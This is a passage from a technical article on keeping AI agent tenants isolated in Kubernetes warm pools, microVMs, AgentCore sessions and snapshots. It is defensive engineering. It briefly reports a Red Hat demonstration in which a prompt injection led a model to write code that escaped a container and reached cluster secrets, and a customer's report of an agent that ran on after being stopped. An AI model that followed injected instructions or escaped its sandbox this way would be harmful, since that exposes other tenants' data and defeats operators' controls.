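          audience: vault            # only for the secrets store
          expirationSeconds: 600     # 10 minutes; kubelet renews it
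```

If the preStop hook never runs, A may lose unsaved work, but B's sandbox is just as clean. If an attacker copies the token, a secrets store that checks tokens on its own will accept the copy for up to ten minutes after the token was issued.

The operator's code has to create the service account before the pod, since Kubernetes rejects a pod whose service account doesn't exist. It also has to delete the pod when the session closes, and the service account afterwards. A separate task should regularly look for finished pods that the code failed to delete, because each one keeps its workspace claim until someone deletes the pod.

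## Do pools of pre-started sandboxes give a new tenant a used one?

The pools in Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project's extension for running agents, hold sandboxes that no tenant has used, and a sandbox doesn't go back to the pool after a session. But a sandbox's storage can remain after the sandbox is deleted. When an engineer at NVIDIA deleted a test tenant's sandbox in June 2026, the tenant's volume stayed behind with a secret still on it.

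Some of the confusion comes from the word "warm", which has two meanings. On a serverless platform such as AWS Lambda, a warm environment has already handled a call, and variables and files from that call may still be there. In Agent Sandbox, "warm" means only that the system started the sandbox in advance.

### The four objects

Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes four kinds of object that the project adds to Kubernetes:

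- A Sandbox manages one pod with a stable name and, if the operator wants it, persistent storage.
- A SandboxTemplate is a blueprint for Sandboxes, including the pod's settings and any volumes.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a set number of unclaimed Sandboxes ready, all built from one template.
- A SandboxClaim is a request for one Sandbox from a pool.

From here on, "claim" means a SandboxClaim, and "PVC" means a persistent volume claim, which requests storage.

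According to Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart*, administrators own the templates, while claims are for users. In a commercial service, the operator's code would normally create a claim when a customer starts a session. A minimal setup looks like this, with example names and sizes:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata: {name: agent}
spec:
  podTemplate:
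    spec:
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.com/agent@sha256:<digest>
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: workspace, mountPath: /workspace}
  volumeClaimTemplates:              # one new PVC per Sandbox
  - metadata: {name: workspace}
    spec:
      accessModes: ["ReadWriteOncePod"]
      resources: {requests: {storage: 10Gi}}
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
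kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata: {name: agents}
spec:
  replicas: 5                        # keep five ready
  sandboxTemplateRef: {name: agent}
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata: {name: session-7f3a9c}     # one per session
spec:
  warmPoolRef: {name: agents}
```

A warm pool makes sandboxes available sooner but doesn't isolate them any better. Red Hat (2026), which offers its own build of Agent Sandbox, treats pools as an optional speed feature, separate from the choice between ordinary containers and lightweight virtual machines.

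### One claim, from pool to deletion

With this setup, tenant A's session goes as follows:

1. Before A arrives, the controller creates five Sandboxes. Each has its own pod and its own PVC, with a name such as `workspace-agents-b8g4w`. Kubernetes downloads the image, attaches the disk and starts the container.
2. A logs in, and the operator's code creates a claim. The controller chooses a ready Sandbox and transfers its ownership from the pool to the claim.
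3. The pool is now one short, so the controller creates another Sandbox, with a new pod and a new PVC.
4. A's agent works in the sandbox. If someone deletes the pod, the controller creates another and attaches the same PVC. Agent Sandbox's *volumeClaimTemplates* demonstrates this by writing a file, deleting the pod and reading the file from the replacement.
5. A's session ends, and the operator's code deletes the claim. Kubernetes then deletes the Sandbox, its pod and its PVC.

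According to the documentation, the PVC is deleted in step 5, but NVIDIA's test had a different result. After step 2, the pool no longer manages A's sandbox. Tenant B's claim gets one of the other sandboxes, which has never run a tenant's code.

Some claims can't use a warm sandbox. Kubernetes fixes a pod's environment variables when it creates the pod, so a claim that sets its own variables gets a sandbox built on request (a cold start). So does a claim that specifies its own PVCs. By default, templates don't let claims do either.

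#### How an operator can still get it wrong

The operator's code can send B into A's sandbox if it mixes up claims. In an example for the project's Python kit, a second client given the name of the first client's claim connects to the same sandbox and reads the file there. A returning tenant needs this feature to get back to its own sandbox. But if the code looks up the wrong name, or keeps A's claim open and assigns it to B, B gets a used sandbox even though the pool worked correctly.

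B might also reach A's sandbox over the network, through the project's optional router, which forwards requests to sandboxes. Release notes for Agent Sandbox 0.5.0rc1, a 2026 test version, describe fixes for vulnerabilities involving unauthenticated requests. The fixes include stricter checks on sandbox IDs and support for optional access tokens, which an operator has to set up.

A template can also put old data into a new sandbox. If the template mounts a package cache that every sandbox can write to, B's unused sandbox will contain whatever A's agent saved in that cache.

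Fixing the template doesn't necessarily fix the sandboxes already in the pool. An unclaimed sandbox from an outdated template is "stale" in Agent Sandbox, and by default it stays in the pool until someone claims or deletes it. After an operator removes a shared cache from the template, the next few tenants could still get sandboxes that mount it. If the pool's update strategy is set to `Recreate`, the controller replaces stale sandboxes immediately.

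### NVIDIA's test

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, and Kubernetes is one of the systems it can run them on. In June 2026, NVIDIA engineer Roshni Malani (rmalani-nv on GitHub) tested on a local cluster whether OpenShell could use the warm pools in Agent Sandbox 0.4.6. *Warm-pooled sandboxes* (rmalani-nv, 2026) is the first account of the results, and a later design issue in the OpenShell repository added details.

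A cold start took a little over four seconds, even with the image already on the machine. With a pool, a claim received a running pod in about 0.13 seconds.

Malani then checked the storage and found that two warm sandboxes had separate PVCs. When a claim took one sandbox, the pool created a new Sandbox with a new PVC and didn't recycle the claimed one.

Finally, Malani wrote the marker `TENANT-A-SECRET` to the claimed sandbox's workspace and deleted the claim. Agent Sandbox deleted the Sandbox, but the PVC was still attached to its volume, with the marker intact.

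The orphaned volume kept the data after the session ended, but this was not yet a leak. Malani didn't report that a second tenant received the volume or read the marker, and the replacement sandbox had its own volume.

### What would turn the orphan into a leak?

B's pod would have to mount A's old volume. The simplest way is for the operator's code to name the old PVC in B's pod, perhaps to save time by reusing disks. It would also happen if the operator deleted the PVC under a Retain reclaim policy and then offered the volume to new PVCs without wiping it.

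Agent Sandbox can also reconnect an old PVC that the operator didn't specify. If a Sandbox is deleted and the operator later creates another with the same name, the controller can adopt a leftover PVC that has no owner. This helps when the same tenant returns. But if an operator names Sandboxes after slots, such as `agent-slot-3`, and gives each free slot to the next tenant, B's Sandbox would have the same name as A's and could adopt A's workspace.

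Version 0.5.0rc1 restricts adoption to objects with the label `agents.x-k8s.io/adoptable: "true"`, and its release notes describe this as the fix for a critical vulnerability. An operator who adds the label to the PVCs in a template would remove that protection for every tenant using that template.

Adoption probably couldn't have exposed Malani's marker. The PVC listed the deleted Sandbox as its owner, and sandboxes in the project's pool examples have names with random endings, so a repeated name is unlikely. The release notes for 0.5.0rc1 also list adoption as a feature that had stopped working, so it may have been broken in 0.4.6.

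### Why did the PVC survive?

Malani blamed `shutdownPolicy`, a setting that defaults to Retain. The current Agent Sandbox API reference doesn't support this explanation, because it describes two settings with that name and both apply only when something expires.

A Sandbox's policy determines whether the Sandbox object remains after the time set in `shutdownTime`. The controller deletes the pod at that time under either policy, and the policy has no effect if the operator sets no time. A claim's policy determines whether the claim's record remains after the claim expires, and the controller deletes the Sandbox either way. Malani deleted the claim by hand, so neither policy should have mattered.

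According to the reference, the PVC belongs to the Sandbox, and Kubernetes deletes it when the Sandbox object goes. This leads to different results for two settings that are both called Retain:

| What happens | Pod | Sandbox object | PVC from the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes only the pod | Replaced | Still there | Still there, and the new pod mounts it |
| The operator suspends the Sandbox | Gone | Still there | Still there |
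| The Sandbox expires under Retain | Gone | Still there | Still there |
| The Sandbox expires under Delete | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The claim expires under Retain or Delete | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Someone deletes the claim | Gone | Gone | Gone |

The last row describes Malani's test, but the PVC was still there when Malani checked. The reference covers a later version of the API, so 0.4.6 may have behaved differently. Or Malani may have checked too soon, because Kubernetes' garbage collector works in the background. Malani doesn't say in the issue how long after the deletion the check took place.

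According to the documentation for current installations, deleting the claim also deletes the PVC. *Overview* uses version 1.0.2 in its installation example. But the release notes for 0.5.0rc1 and Agent Sandbox 0.4.6 don't mention a fix for orphaned PVCs, so it would be sensible to repeat Malani's test before relying on the documentation. An operator can claim a sandbox, write a file, delete the claim and check a few minutes later whether the PVC is gone. Even if it is, the volume's reclaim policy determines whether the underlying disk is also deleted.

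A similar mistake affected another sandbox project in May 2026. According to xfgong (2026), every deleted sandbox left behind a PVC that the software had created, because the developers had assumed the reclaim policy would clean it up. That policy takes effect only after the PVC is deleted, and nothing deleted it. The proposed fix deletes these PVCs only if the operator turns on a setting that is off by default.

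### OpenShell's rules for warm pools

A security review of Malani's first proposal found no immediate way to exploit it, but warned that a careless implementation could expose one sandbox's files or credentials to another. Malani moved the proposal to the design issue and added rules to prevent this.

#### Use each sandbox once

A pre-started sandbox can't run a tenant's code while it is in the pool. Once a tenant has claimed it, the system must destroy the sandbox and its workspace after the session.

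This rule doesn't make claims slower. Claiming a pre-started sandbox takes about 0.1 seconds instead of four because work such as choosing a node and starting the software happens before the claim. A new sandbox benefits from this as much as a recycled one would.

A pool requires keeping some sandboxes idle. If five sessions begin every second and a replacement takes four seconds to start, about 20 replacements are starting at any moment, so the pool needs at least 20 spare sandboxes to keep up. Each pool also serves only one combination of image, memory, processor and other settings. Malani left GPU sandboxes out of the first version because idle GPUs are expensive.

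#### Give each agent a private workspace

The issue discusses two kinds of writable workspace. A PVC for each sandbox preserves an agent's files if its pod has to move to another node, but the system must then delete the PVC reliably however the session ends. An emptyDir volume leaves no separate storage object to delete.

Malani chose emptyDir, which avoids the orphaned volume found in the test, but an agent loses its files if Kubernetes replaces its pod. Another contributor to OpenShell welcomed the work but asked that it stay compatible with a setup where each user has a lasting PVC and only the pod is disposable.

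#### Mount shared data read-only

Agents often need the same large datasets or models. OpenShell's design puts these on a separate volume that every sandbox can read but none can change, so one tenant's agent can't leave anything there for another's to find. The volume must not contain any tenant's secrets, since every agent can read it.

According to the issue, letting agents share their own output, such as a build cache, is a separate decision for the operator, who must keep credentials out of the shared output.

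#### Tie identity to the claim

A pod that starts on request can receive its tenant's identity at startup, but a warm pod starts before it has a tenant, so OpenShell has to establish the identity later. When OpenShell's gateway, the central service that manages sandboxes, creates a claim, it attaches a sandbox ID to the pod as an annotation (a metadata note). The pod then requests a token from the gateway that gives it access to that sandbox's settings and credentials.

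If the gateway trusted the annotation alone, an attacker who managed to put A's ID on B's pod could get A's token. The gateway would therefore make four checks first:

1. The request comes from the pod it claims to come from, with the right name and unique ID.
2. The pod belongs to exactly one Sandbox, and that Sandbox belongs to exactly one claim.
3. The claim still exists and lists that Sandbox as the one it received.
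4. The gateway's own stored record links this claim to the sandbox ID in the annotation.

The gateway refuses the token if any check fails. The record includes the claim's unique ID as well as its name. With only the name, if someone deleted A's claim and created another with the same name for B, B's pod could get A's identity from the old record.

#### Which rules were adopted?

Malani's code implements all four rules. *RFC 0005* (Malani, 2026) describes an emptyDir workspace, an optional shared volume that agents can only read, claimed pods that never return to the pool, and the identity checks. It also sets `shutdownPolicy` to Delete on claims. If the current API reference is right, the emptyDir workspace prevents orphaned volumes, and the policy adds little.

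Only requests for the operator's own trusted image can use a pool, and requests for any other image get a cold start. Requests for a custom security policy also get a cold start, because a warm pod applies its restrictions when it starts and can't loosen them later.

In *feat(kubernetes): warm-pooled sandboxes via agent-sandbox extension CRDs*, rmalani-nv reports that the code passed an isolation test on a local cluster. In the test, a new claim didn't expose the previous claim's workspace, and agents couldn't write to the shared volume.

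But OpenShell itself had not adopted the code by the end of June 2026. The proposed change was still open, and warm pools would be off by default even if the maintainers accepted it. One reviewer objected that the proposal altered too many parts of OpenShell and suggested settling other planned changes first.

### Attaching a tenant's files to a running pod

An emptyDir workspace suits a tenant with no saved files, but a returning tenant wants the files from last time. Kubernetes can't attach a persistent volume to a pod that is already running, so an operator can either accept a cold start or add the files by other means. According to Google Cloud, a cold start that has to attach a disk takes several seconds.

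Agent Sandbox's *Dynamic Storage Late-Binding for GKE Sandbox Warm Pools* gives an example of the second approach on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service. All tenants' directories are on one shared network drive. A storage service runs on every node with privileged access to the machine, and it connects a tenant's directory to a warm pod as follows:

1. The warm pod starts with an empty emptyDir volume at /workspace. Its start-up script waits for a file called `.ready`.
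2. Tenant A's claim receives the pod. The operator's code looks up the pod's unique ID and its node.
3. The code sends the storage service on that node a request containing A's user ID and the pod's unique ID.
4. The service mounts A's directory inside the pod's emptyDir directory on the host. A setting on the volume makes the mount visible inside the running container.
5. The service gives the agent permission to write to the files and creates `.ready`. The agent starts work.

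When the session ends, the operator's code has to call the service to unmount the directory before Kubernetes deletes the pod. Otherwise, the directory is still busy and the kubelet can't finish cleaning up. The example uses finalizers on the claim and the pod to delay their deletion until the directory is unmounted. The guide performs these steps by hand, but a real service would need a controller to do them.

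The guide's two-tenant test writes `secret_222.txt` to user 222's directory and confirms that the file doesn't appear in user 111's sandbox. This shows that two correct mounts stay separate, but it doesn't test what happens when the operator's code has a bug.

#### A wrong mount

If the operator's code sent A's user ID with the unique ID of B's pod, the service would mount A's directory in B's sandbox. B's agent could then read all the files A had saved there and, in the default mode, change or delete them. This could happen even if B's pod were new, so neither single-use sandboxes nor cleanup would prevent it.

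Kubernetes couldn't detect the mistake because it has no record of the mount. The storage service may not be able to detect it either, since the design also lets operators deliberately mount one directory in several pods so that agents can work together.

Snapshots, which here are saved copies of a tenant's directory, can also expose one tenant's files to another. If a request includes a snapshot ID, the service mounts that snapshot instead of the user's current files. A request with B's user ID and A's snapshot ID could therefore give B an older copy of A's files, unless the service or the operator's code checks who owns the snapshot.

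An operator could reduce these risks with checks like those in OpenShell's design. Before mounting anything, the service would look up the pod's claim, find the tenant in a record that only the operator can change, and choose that tenant's directory. A wrong user ID in the request would then cause an error instead of exposing A's files.

#### A stale mount

If the operator's code fails to unmount A's directory, the directory remains visible to any process still running in A's old pod. B's new pod has its own unique ID and emptyDir directory, so it doesn't receive the old mount. B would see A's files only if the operator reused A's pod.

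A program that A left running could also read the files B creates if the operator names directories after reusable slots, then empties A's directory and assigns it to B while A's old pod still has it mounted. The guide advises unmounting a directory from all pods before deleting it, though its stated reason is to avoid write errors and damaged data.

#### The storage service itself

The service can reach every tenant's directory, so anyone who takes control of it can read them all. A program that can only send it requests might still be able to mount or delete another tenant's files. In the guide, the service accepts requests only from within its own pod. In production, the operator's controller would need to reach the service, and the operator would need to block requests from agents. The guide recommends keeping the service in a separate namespace from the agents.

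Deleting a sandbox leaves its late-bound directory on the shared drive until the operator's code requests the directory's deletion. Snapshots are stored in a different directory and need separate deletion requests. If tenant A closes its account and the operator deletes only A's current files, A's snapshots remain, and a later request with the wrong snapshot ID could still mount one for tenant B.

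## What do separate kernels and virtual machines protect, and what do their snapshots keep?

A separate kernel makes it harder for tenant B's agent to break out of its sandbox and read tenant A's data elsewhere on the node. It doesn't stop B from reading files that A left in a sandbox or volume the operator reuses for B, or in a cache that both tenants can write to. Snapshots add another risk because they save a sandbox's memory, which can remain after the sandbox is deleted.

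### Which kernel holds a tenant's data?

Linux keeps recently used files in spare memory, called the page cache, so that it doesn't have to read them from disk again. A's data can therefore be in a kernel's page cache as well as in the memory of A's own processes.

Standard containers on the same machine share its kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose all of them.

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the node. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. A program called Sentry acts as the container's kernel and handles most system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. Another program, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. Sentry is itself a process on the node, so the node's kernel still supplies its memory and can still cache the files.

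Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Kata can create these machines with Firecracker, a program that cloud services can also use without Kubernetes. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own virtual machine. The system uses Firecracker because it starts quickly and emulates only a few devices, which leaves an attacker less to exploit.

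| Sandbox | Kernel that A's programs use | What disappears with the sandbox | What the node may still have in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container | The node's kernel | A's processes and their memory | Cached files that still exist, such as those on a hostPath volume |
| gVisor | Sentry, a process on the node | A's processes, Sentry and Sentry's own caches | Cached files that still exist |
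| Kata Containers | A guest kernel for each pod | The whole virtual machine, including its page cache | Cached parts of volumes or the virtual disk |
| Firecracker microVM | A guest kernel for each machine | The whole virtual machine, including its page cache | Cached parts of the virtual disk |

With all four, Linux zeroes freed memory, so B can't recover A's old memory with an ordinary request. The extra kernel matters when B's agent attacks the system.

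Red Hat demonstrates such an attack with a prompt injection, in which a malicious user manipulates a model into writing harmful code. The code escaped from a standard container and reached the cluster's secrets, but it didn't escape from a Kata virtual machine. Red Hat, which sells the Kata-based product, doesn't say which weakness the code exploited, so the demonstration doesn't show how easy it would be to escape from a container on a well-configured node.

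In an April 2026 panel reported by Superuser, the OpenInfra community's magazine, NVIDIA's Hema Bontha said that Kata leaves nothing in memory for another agent to pick up. That is true only if the operator destroys the virtual machine after each session. Zvonko Kaiser, also of NVIDIA, warned that the infrastructure's owner can still read a Kata virtual machine's memory, and that other tenants might too. They would presumably have to break out to the host first. Kaiser recommended confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts memory while programs use it.

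### What does stronger isolation cost?

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports the overhead of running healthcare agents under gVisor on Kubernetes. Opening a network connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and sequential file reads had an overhead of 20–40%. Neither mattered much for those agents, because each reply from the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The file overhead would matter more for an agent that compiles code or searches large directories. gVisor also doesn't support every system call, so some programs that run in a standard container don't run under it.

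The main drawback of virtual machines is their startup time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that booting a Firecracker microVM on AWS Lambda, including a minimal Linux system and its network, takes about 200 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* still reports a time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that Kata takes longer to start and uses more resources than an ordinary Docker container. Part of the extra resource use is memory, since every machine needs room for its own kernel, and two machines that read the same library may each cache a copy.

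These figures come from different systems and measure different things, so they can't rank the three runtimes.

Loading the agent's code can take much longer than booting the machine. On Lambda, Brooker and colleagues found that downloading and preparing a customer's code took from 20 milliseconds to 60 seconds. Restoring a Firecracker snapshot of a machine that had already done this work took as little as 4 milliseconds. According to *Aquifer* (2026), snapshots remain the main way to shorten microVM start-up, because each new machine needs its own virtual processors, disks and network interfaces. An operator who moves to virtual machines for security therefore has a strong reason to also use snapshots.

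### Requiring a runtime for every sandbox

In Kubernetes, the `runtimeClassName` field sets a pod's runtime. If a developer leaves the field out, the pod normally runs as a standard container, with no warning. An administrator can prevent this with an admission policy, a rule that the API server checks before it accepts an object.

This minimal example rejects any Agent Sandbox object that doesn't use gVisor:

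```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata: {name: require-gvisor}
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail                # reject if the check itself fails
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["agents.x-k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["sandboxes"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
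      has(object.spec.podTemplate.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.podTemplate.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'
    message: "All Sandboxes must use runtimeClassName: gvisor"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata: {name: require-gvisor}
spec:
  policyName: require-gvisor         # no effect without this binding
  validationActions: [Deny]
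```

The Agent Sandbox project publishes a fuller policy, described in Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*. The policy requires Kubernetes 1.30 or later. It checks init containers and temporary debugging containers as well as the main ones, so nobody can hide a privileged container among them. It also forbids hostPath volumes and the hostIPC setting, which blocks two of the ways files on a node can outlast a pod. It doesn't list any controls for persistent volumes, so a sandbox can pass every check and still mount A's old workspace.

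The policy would reject the example pod specification from the section on cleanup hooks if an operator turned it into a Sandbox. The example mounts a short-lived token for a secrets store, and the policy blocks all such tokens. The example also lacks the processor and memory limits that the policy requires.

The policy has other limits. It covers only Sandbox objects, so administrators need a separate rule for anyone who may create ordinary pods. It checks only the name `gvisor`, and an administrator decides which program that name refers to on each node. If the policy rejects a claim's sandbox, the error appears in the controller's log, where the developer who made the claim may not see it.

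### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore, the AWS service from the first section, gives each session its own microVM. By default, it ends a session after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. The operator doesn't choose a runtime or write a cleanup hook.

AWS's *microVMs* and *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeat the promise that "memory is sanitized" after each session, but neither they nor the AWS page on isolated sessions explains what this means. AWS might overwrite the memory when the microVM ends, or just before the next microVM uses it. Either would protect the next tenant, but only the first would quickly remove A's data from the physical machine, where someone with access to the host could otherwise read it. A customer can't inspect the host to find out which AWS does.

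#### Entering another user's session

A mistake in the operator's code can send B into A's session, but B may also be able to get in deliberately. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, AgentCore checks the format of a session ID but not whether the session belongs to the caller. If an operator's server uses one AWS identity for all its customers and accepts session IDs from their browsers, B can get into A's session by sending its ID.

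Session IDs must have at least 33 characters, but length alone doesn't make them hard to guess. AWS's sample code uses `user-123456-conversation-12345678` and mentions a random identifier as an alternative. A random ID is safer but could still end up in a log or a shared link. AWS therefore tells operators to look up the ID on their own server from the logged-in user's identity, and never to accept it directly from the customer.

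For high-security services, AWS also recommends a separate AWS identity for each tenant. AgentCore grants access to a runtime (its term for a deployed agent), not to individual sessions, so separate identities seem to keep tenants apart only if each tenant has its own runtime.

Shared AWS permissions are a risk here, as they are on Lambda, because any code in a microVM can read the credentials of the AWS role it runs under. In October 2026 AWS added session context keys, which let a single policy restrict each session to its own data (AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). The keys work only on V2 of the platform, and V1 is the default.

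#### A report of a session that didn't stop

In *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore customer describes an agent that looped for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. When the customer tried to stop the session, AgentCore returned a message that the session couldn't be found or had already been terminated, but the container kept running and calling the language model. The customer also reports that AgentCore tried to back up the agent's workspace before shutting it down, and that the backup never finished because the agent kept writing files. The customer ended the loop by removing the agent's permission to call models.

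This is one customer's report, and it doesn't describe any data reaching another tenant. The customer inferred from an ambiguous error message that AgentCore had marked the session as terminated. If the account is accurate, an operator can't take a "terminated" status as proof that A's processes have stopped and their memory is gone.

#### Storage that outlasts the microVM

Until March 2026, an agent on AgentCore lost its files when its session stopped, unless it had saved them elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a preview feature that keeps up to 1 GB of files per session. A new microVM receives those files if it starts under the same session ID. AWS deletes the files after 14 days without use, or when the operator updates the agent's version.

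AWS keeps each session's storage separate, but this storage prolongs the effects of a mix-up of session IDs. B could use A's ID to reach A's files up to two weeks after A's microVM stopped, instead of only while it was running.

Operators can also attach their own network file system. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* explains that AgentCore mounts it into every session and runs all file operations under one user ID. Ordinary file permissions therefore can't keep A's files from B. For shared datasets and tools, the operator can make the file system read-only by leaving out the write permission.

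Since November 2026, agents on V2 can also mount an ordinary Amazon S3 storage bucket. Each session gets its own folder if the operator includes `{runtimeSessionId}` in the folder path. If the path is fixed, all sessions share one folder, so omitting the placeholder could expose every tenant's files.

#### Several agents on one machine

In August 2026, AWS added a second way to run agents, called Instances, which uses full virtual machines in the operator's own AWS account. Its sessions can run for 14 days instead of eight hours. According to AWS's *Instances*, two runtimes with the same infrastructure settings share a machine if the operator calls them with the same session ID.

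Kamino (2026), in *AgentCore Runtime Instances have been released!*, ran two agents on the same machine, one to write a haiku and one to review it. The reviewer read the haiku directly from the shared disk. After Kamino stopped and restarted the session, the reviewer ran on a different machine, but the haiku was still on the disk because AWS keeps the disk until someone deletes the session.

In another of Kamino's tests, one agent couldn't open a network connection to its neighbour. This isn't reliable protection, since AWS states that agents on one instance have no security boundary between them and must trust each other. An operator who put two tenants in one session to save money would lose the separation that microVMs provide.

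### What does a snapshot contain?

A snapshot lets an operator stop paying for an idle sandbox and bring it back later with its programs still running. It therefore has to save the parts of A's session that would normally disappear first. In the example from the first section, the customer table existed only in a Python process's memory, but a snapshot also writes it to a file.

A snapshot writes passwords and encryption keys held in memory to storage, even though, as Brooker and colleagues point out, a programmer may have deliberately kept them in memory so that they would never reach a disk.

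Cleaning a sandbox before taking a snapshot may not keep deleted data out of the saved file. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that several agent platforms based on microVMs write the full guest memory to storage. That includes the guest kernel's page cache and any freed memory that the kernel hasn't yet cleared. If A's agent deletes a token and exits just before the snapshot, the token may still be in the saved file, and anyone who can open the file could search for it. Turning on init_on_free in the guest kernel would reduce this risk, but not for data in programs that are still running.

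#### Kubernetes container checkpoints

Kubernetes can save the state of a single running container as a checkpoint. The kubelet calls the container runtime, which uses CRIU, a Linux tool that records the memory, open files and other state of a group of processes. The runtime then writes the checkpoint to an archive on the node, by default under /var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints.

Only the node's root user should be able to read the archive, but anyone who gets a copy can read A's memory from it. Deleting the pod doesn't remove the archive, which stays until an administrator deletes it or replaces the disk.

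Agent platforms may create checkpoints far more often than an administrator would. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a research system that takes a checkpoint while an agent waits for the language model, so that the agent can undo a step. The system writes CRIU files and also keeps frozen copies of the agent's processes in memory, which let it restore the agent in a few milliseconds. An operator of such a system would have to delete both the files and the frozen copies when A's session ends.

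#### GKE Pod snapshots

GKE can save a snapshot of a pod's memory and files, and optionally its GPU state, to a Cloud Storage bucket. It uploads the snapshot with the permissions of the pod's own service account (Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots*). Pod snapshots require gVisor and don't work with microVM sandboxes, according to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*.

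If A's and B's pods use the same service account, they have the same access to the bucket. B's agent might then be able to download A's snapshot, if the account can read the bucket and the agent can use the account's credentials. Giving each tenant a separate account and storage location would prevent this.

A new pod can also start from A's snapshot by mistake. The operator can select a snapshot by putting its name in the pod's annotations, as Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot* shows. If the operator's code puts the name of A's snapshot on B's pod, B's agent could resume with A's Python process still running and the customer table loaded. GKE can also choose a snapshot itself. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, a program on each node determines when to restore new pods from existing snapshots, following policies that select pods by their labels. An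 operator who snapshots tenants' sessions needs to make sure no policy lets a pod restore from another tenant's snapshot.

The same policies set how long GKE keeps snapshots. GKE closes active external connections when it restores a pod, so B wouldn't inherit A's open database connection, but B could still inherit the password that A's program used to open that connection.

#### Firecracker snapshots

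Operators use Firecracker snapshots in two different ways. One is to save a tenant's session so that it can continue later. E2B, a company that runs agent sandboxes on Firecracker, offers this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how E2B briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it continue. The operator can then create new sandboxes from the snapshot using its ID. The operator's code has to record which tenant each ID belongs to, for the same reason as with GKE.

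Others save a prepared agent once, before any customer has used it, and start every session from a copy. AgentCore does this on V2, taking the snapshot when the agent first reports that it is ready. Session storage isn't available then, so A's saved files can't get into the snapshot that way. AWS deletes the snapshot once no endpoint (an address through which customers reach the agent) uses that version. Deletion can take up to eight hours because running sessions have to end first.

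The operator can still put private data into the shared snapshot. In November 2026 AWS added a warm-up hook, which runs the operator's code during preparation so that large programs are already in memory. If that code loads a real customer's spreadsheet to warm up the agent, every later session starts with the spreadsheet in memory.

| Snapshot | What it contains | Where it is | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
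|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes checkpoint | One container's processes, memory and changed files | The node's disk | Node administrators and anyone with a copy | Until someone deletes it |
| GKE Pod snapshot | A pod's memory and files, optionally GPU state | A Cloud Storage bucket | Anyone with read access to the bucket | As long as the retention policy allows |
| Firecracker snapshot on the operator's own machines | A microVM's whole memory, usually with a copy of its disk | Wherever the operator saves it | Anyone who can open the files | Until someone deletes it |
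| AgentCore V2 snapshot | A prepared agent, before any session | AWS's own storage | AWS; each session also runs from a copy | Until no endpoint uses it, plus up to eight hours |

### Why do copies produce the same "random" values?

Even a snapshot with no tenant data can cause a leak if the operator makes several copies of it. Many programs get random numbers from a generator that starts with an unpredictable value, called a seed, and calculates the rest from it. If *s* is the generator's hidden state and *r* is the number it returns, then:

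rₙ = g(sₙ)

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ)

These steps are deterministic after the seed. A snapshot saves the current state *s*, so every copy starts from the same *s* and returns the same sequence of numbers.

Suppose the operator's image includes a small file server that creates a secret link for each upload. The server seeds its random number generator when it starts, and the operator then takes a snapshot. A and B each get a copy. If both upload a file, their servers create the same link. If B can reach A's server over the network, B can use its own link there to download A's file.

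Brooker and colleagues warn that encryption can fail in the same way. Some common methods need a different one-time value for every message and are no longer secure if a value is used twice with the same key. The paper cites earlier researchers who exploited reused virtual machine snapshots to attack TLS 1.0, an old version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Every copy also contains the same identifiers and tokens that a program created before the snapshot.

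The platform can give the guest kernel new random data after each restore, but this doesn't fix generators inside programs, which keep their own state. Brooker and colleagues describe three ways to alert those programs:

- With MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, a program marks the memory that holds its generator's state. The kernel clears that memory before the snapshot, and the program gets a new seed when it finds zeros there. A program can also mark passwords and keys so that they stay out of the snapshot. The check adds about 600 nanoseconds to each request for a random number.
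- VmGenId, which Microsoft introduced, gives the virtual machine a 128-bit number that changes when someone copies or restores the machine. Ordinary programs usually can't read it directly.
- SysGenId lets ordinary Linux programs watch for such a change. The platform can wait until all of them have responded before it sends the first request.

The first and third were proposals for Linux, so an operator can't assume that a given kernel has them. AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends that random number generators used with its Firecracker snapshots read from the kernel's /dev/random or /dev/urandom. It also supplies a patched version of the encryption library OpenSSL and tells developers to create IDs and secrets only after a machine has started.

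Copies restored from the same snapshot also share their memory layout. Operating systems normally place programs at unpredictable addresses, which makes many attacks harder. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that an attacker who learns the layout of one copy may know it for the others, and suggests making a new snapshot from time to time.

### A safe order for using snapshots

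An operator can get the speed of snapshots without copying one tenant's data to another by doing the steps in this order:

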